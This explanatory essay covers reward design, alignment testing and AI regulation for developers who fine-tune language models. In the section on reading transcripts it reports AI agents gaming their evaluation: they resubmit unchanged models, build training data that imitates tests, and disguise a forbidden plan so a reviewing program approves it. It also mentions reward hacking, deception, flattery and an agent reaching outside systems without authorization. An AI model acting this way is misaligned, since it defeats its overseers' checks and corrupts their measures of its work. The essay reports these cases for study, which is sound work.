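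Choosing between two rewards is also easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. All 11 could see the total reward their weights gave each trajectory in 15 ranked pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not.

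That large gap comes from very few people. The researchers report a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 points for five participants, which is only possible if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. The work was still laborious. Participants adjusted their weights about 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues also used a smoothed version of the coefficient as a training objective for reward models. It matched or beat the usual objective on three simulated tasks. A developer who does this needs fresh comparisons for the check, since the reward model has already learned from the old ones.

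Choosing which replies to rank is the hard part with a language model. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 varied trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, but customer emails vary far more than routes around a four-by-four grid. Training will also push the model towards replies that it rarely writes today, so the shop should add some of those by hand, including a few that are charming but dishonest.

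### Treating the written reward as evidence

A ranking covers only the cases that somebody thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses the others by treating a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but good evidence only about the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

Suppose she wrote the weights $\tilde w$ while thinking of a training environment $\tilde M$. The method gives each candidate $w$ for what she really meant the probability

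$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that the designer's written reward produces in training, such as how much grass a robot crosses. $w^{\top}\tilde\phi$ is how good that behaviour would be if $w$ were the true reward. $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, and $\beta$ is the designer's assumed competence. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, so giving every behaviour a high reward does not make a candidate more probable.

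In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has no lava, and the designer forgets that lava exists. All possible weights on lava would produce the same behaviour on that map, so the formula leaves them as plausible as they were before.

Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A route across one lava square takes four steps, a detour takes eight, and the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10.

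| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −4 | 6 | 16 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises average reward still crosses the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had theirs choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which goes around the lava.

On test maps with 5% lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 noisy measurements of each square. Both robots found the task much harder when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. The researchers supplied the faulty rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles the mistakes people make in practice.

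The method also has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold too, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer would work better than permanent caution. The method also has to plan separately for many candidate rewards, which for a language model could mean a training run for each. The shop can still apply the principle by writing down which kinds of email it had in mind when it wrote the grader and sending any other kind, such as a report of an electric shock, to an employee.

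### Choosing cases that expose a fault

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) applies the same reasoning to choosing test cases. Its program keeps a set of candidate rewards that fit what the designer has written so far, then looks for the situation in which her next revision should narrow the set most. For example, if there are four equally likely candidates, a stretch of road where all four would make the car drive the same way rules out none of them, while one where two would make it overtake and two would make it brake lets her revision rule out half.

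The researchers tried this with 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution. The experts wrote rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, then revised them over four rounds as new traffic situations arrived. The situations were chosen by the program, by a difficulty ranking (based on how close the other cars and obstacles were) or at random. On new roads, the rewards revised on the program's situations led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road. In several of the most revealing situations, the car passed another one far too closely but committed none of the violations that the researchers were counting.

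The appliance shop could imitate this without software by looking for emails for which two sensible readings of its refund policy give different answers. It would probably learn more about its grader from an email about a kettle that broke on day 29 and was reported on day 31 than from another hundred ordinary complaints.

A designer can also write a separate reward for each environment instead of one for all of them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people do this for a grid task and a robot-arm task, then inferred a common reward from what they wrote. Across the two tasks, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward, and the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments was 69.8% smaller. The 30 people in the grid study were online workers rather than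 experts, and they were copying a route the researchers had shown them. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered. Customer emails also each contain only some of the features that matter, so a rubric for each type of email may be easier to get right than one rubric for all of them.

### A test that training never sees

Once training has started, the developer needs at least one measure that isn't part of the reward. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) relied heavily on such measures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August that examined whether AI agents could repair a model's behaviour with little human help.

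The researchers chose ten failures and a small open model for each. The failures included flattery, deception, invented facts, leaking private information and reward hacking. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, used about 30 minutes of computing on each attempt and shared their results. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use any test data.

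The score they were trying to raise combined three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much a method had closed the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so a method can't score well by neglecting one test. A method was also disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

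The researchers hid one more test for each failure from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untreated model on the hidden test for all ten failures, so the agents had not merely learned to pass the tests they knew about. When agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not carry over, which is direct evidence for measuring a fault in several ways.

The hidden test became less useful as an independent check once the researchers used it to choose which method to study further. For the final check they used Petri, a tool that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and models treated with the chosen methods did better than untreated ones on almost every failure. The shop needs the same arrangement on a smaller scale, with one set of emails for choosing between versions and another that nobody scores until the choice is final.

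### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, which Chen's team then implemented and tested. On all seven failures, the agents' best method did better than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

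Anthropic says it views this "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine. The people submitted one idea and never saw a result, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest would still be about 8 points above the average.

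On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. These figures should be compared with care, because the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, while the 85% is an average over the best method from each of several runs. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Still, the agents cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 that didn't. Anthropic has released the software. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already introduced a similar agent, which fine-tunes away flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks.

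In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced these scores.

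A downstream developer's main obstacle is that the agents need a test to work on. Public benchmarks exist for flattery and deception, but the shop would have to write its own test for false promises about kettles, so its staff would still be deciding what counts as a good reply. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether a repair survives heavy reinforcement training on other tasks, so a developer should test a repaired model again after tuning it.

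### Reading what the model did

A monitor read all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), which scores alone would not have shown. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping it would score higher by chance. In others, an agent built training data that imitated a test, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing program would approve it. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts.

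So transcript review has a measured benefit. It catches faults that a score misses, as when Cursor's monitoring caught its model reading leftover files. It is harder to know how many faults it misses. The monitor in this study was the same model as the agents, and it relied partly on the agents saying what they were doing. Anthropic also reported that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems missed a set of relevant runs, and that its audits before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

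A small company can check its layer by reading a random sample of replies. If the shop's staff check 300 replies against the order record and find no false promises, the true rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a sample of that size would contain no false promises only about one time in twenty.

### Releasing in stages and testing again

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches what happens and then widens access. The case for doing this rests on reasoning and particular incidents rather than experiments. Staged release limits the harm from a fault, but it is a weak way to find rare ones. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a first stage of 5,000 conversations has only about a 39% chance of containing an example, and someone still has to notice it. Staged release also fails if the developer watches the wrong thing. OpenAI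 released its flattering GPT-4o update widely after a small group of users tried it and liked it.

Safety tests need repeating after every change, because researchers have shown many times that harmless training data, a new role in the prompt or one added sentence can change how a model behaves. They haven't measured how many faults a company avoids by making these tests routine. It still seems a safe recommendation, because the test set already exists after the first run and running it again takes little extra work.

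The most common mistake is making the test too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 4%, a developer needs to send about 1,100 requests to each version of the model. With only 100 requests, an increase from two harmful answers to four could easily be chance. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that has begun to refuse too much.

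### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

European law requires few of these checks of most downstream developers. The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. Providers must document the model, tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

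Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

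The shop's training falls far below both fallback thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 5,000 emails of 500 tokens each with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about $2\times10^{17}$ operations. That is about 1/160,000 of the lower threshold. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

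Cursor may be one of the few, because it did 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. If Moonshot used the other 15% to train the base model, Cursor used more than five times the original amount, far above the threshold of one third.

Even then, a modifier has to document only its own changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the modifier of a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

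The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

A downstream developer can also have duties because of what its product does, regardless of who trained the model. The Act sets stricter rules for high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants but not answering emails about kettles. An amending law that took effect in July delayed those rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

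### American state laws

American state laws on frontier AI target the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar companies.

Neither law is likely to cover a firm that lightly tunes a model or writes a system prompt. But SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its compute total, so a large company that heavily trains another developer's frontier model could be covered. For everyone else, the rules that matter are mostly ordinary consumer protection and liability law and the supplier's terms of use. For example, OpenAI, not a regulator, cut off the Kumma bear's maker from its models.

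### Should downstream developers have more duties?

The main argument for wider duties is that nobody else can check. A base model's maker can test the model it releases, but not the thousands of versions that others make from it, and if the weights are public, the maker may not know those versions exist. The people at risk, such as a child with a talking toy bear, can't inspect the model either.

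The one-third threshold also has little to do with harm. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with a single pass through ordinary instructions, using a tiny fraction of the computing needed to count as a provider. The threshold makes more sense as a test of who has built a substantially new model, which is closer to what the Commission wanted.

The European Commission, however, argues that most developers should be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". The number of fine-tuned models partly supports this view. OpenAI's customers alone trained hundreds of thousands, most of them presumably as routine as the shop's, and no regulator could read a report on each. The burden would be heaviest for small firms, and some might avoid it by using an untested prompt instead of a tested fine-tune.

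A second objection is that if the law names a test, companies will tune their models to pass it, making the test a less reliable measure of safety. Anthropic's audits missed serious problems even though it has far more staff for this work than any appliance shop. A certificate from a weaker audit could give customers confidence they shouldn't have.

Cloud providers such as Amazon or Microsoft could do some of the testing instead, by running the same safety tests on every model before and after a customer tunes it on their systems and showing the customer both sets of results. This would cost each customer very little, but it wouldn't cover models that people download and train themselves.

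These objections apply mainly to a broad duty to prove that a model is safe. They are weaker against a narrow duty that would require developers to test the base model and their own version on the same requests and keep the results. This duty would apply to products for children, medical advice or agents that handle money. It would have required FoloToy to test its bear before selling it.
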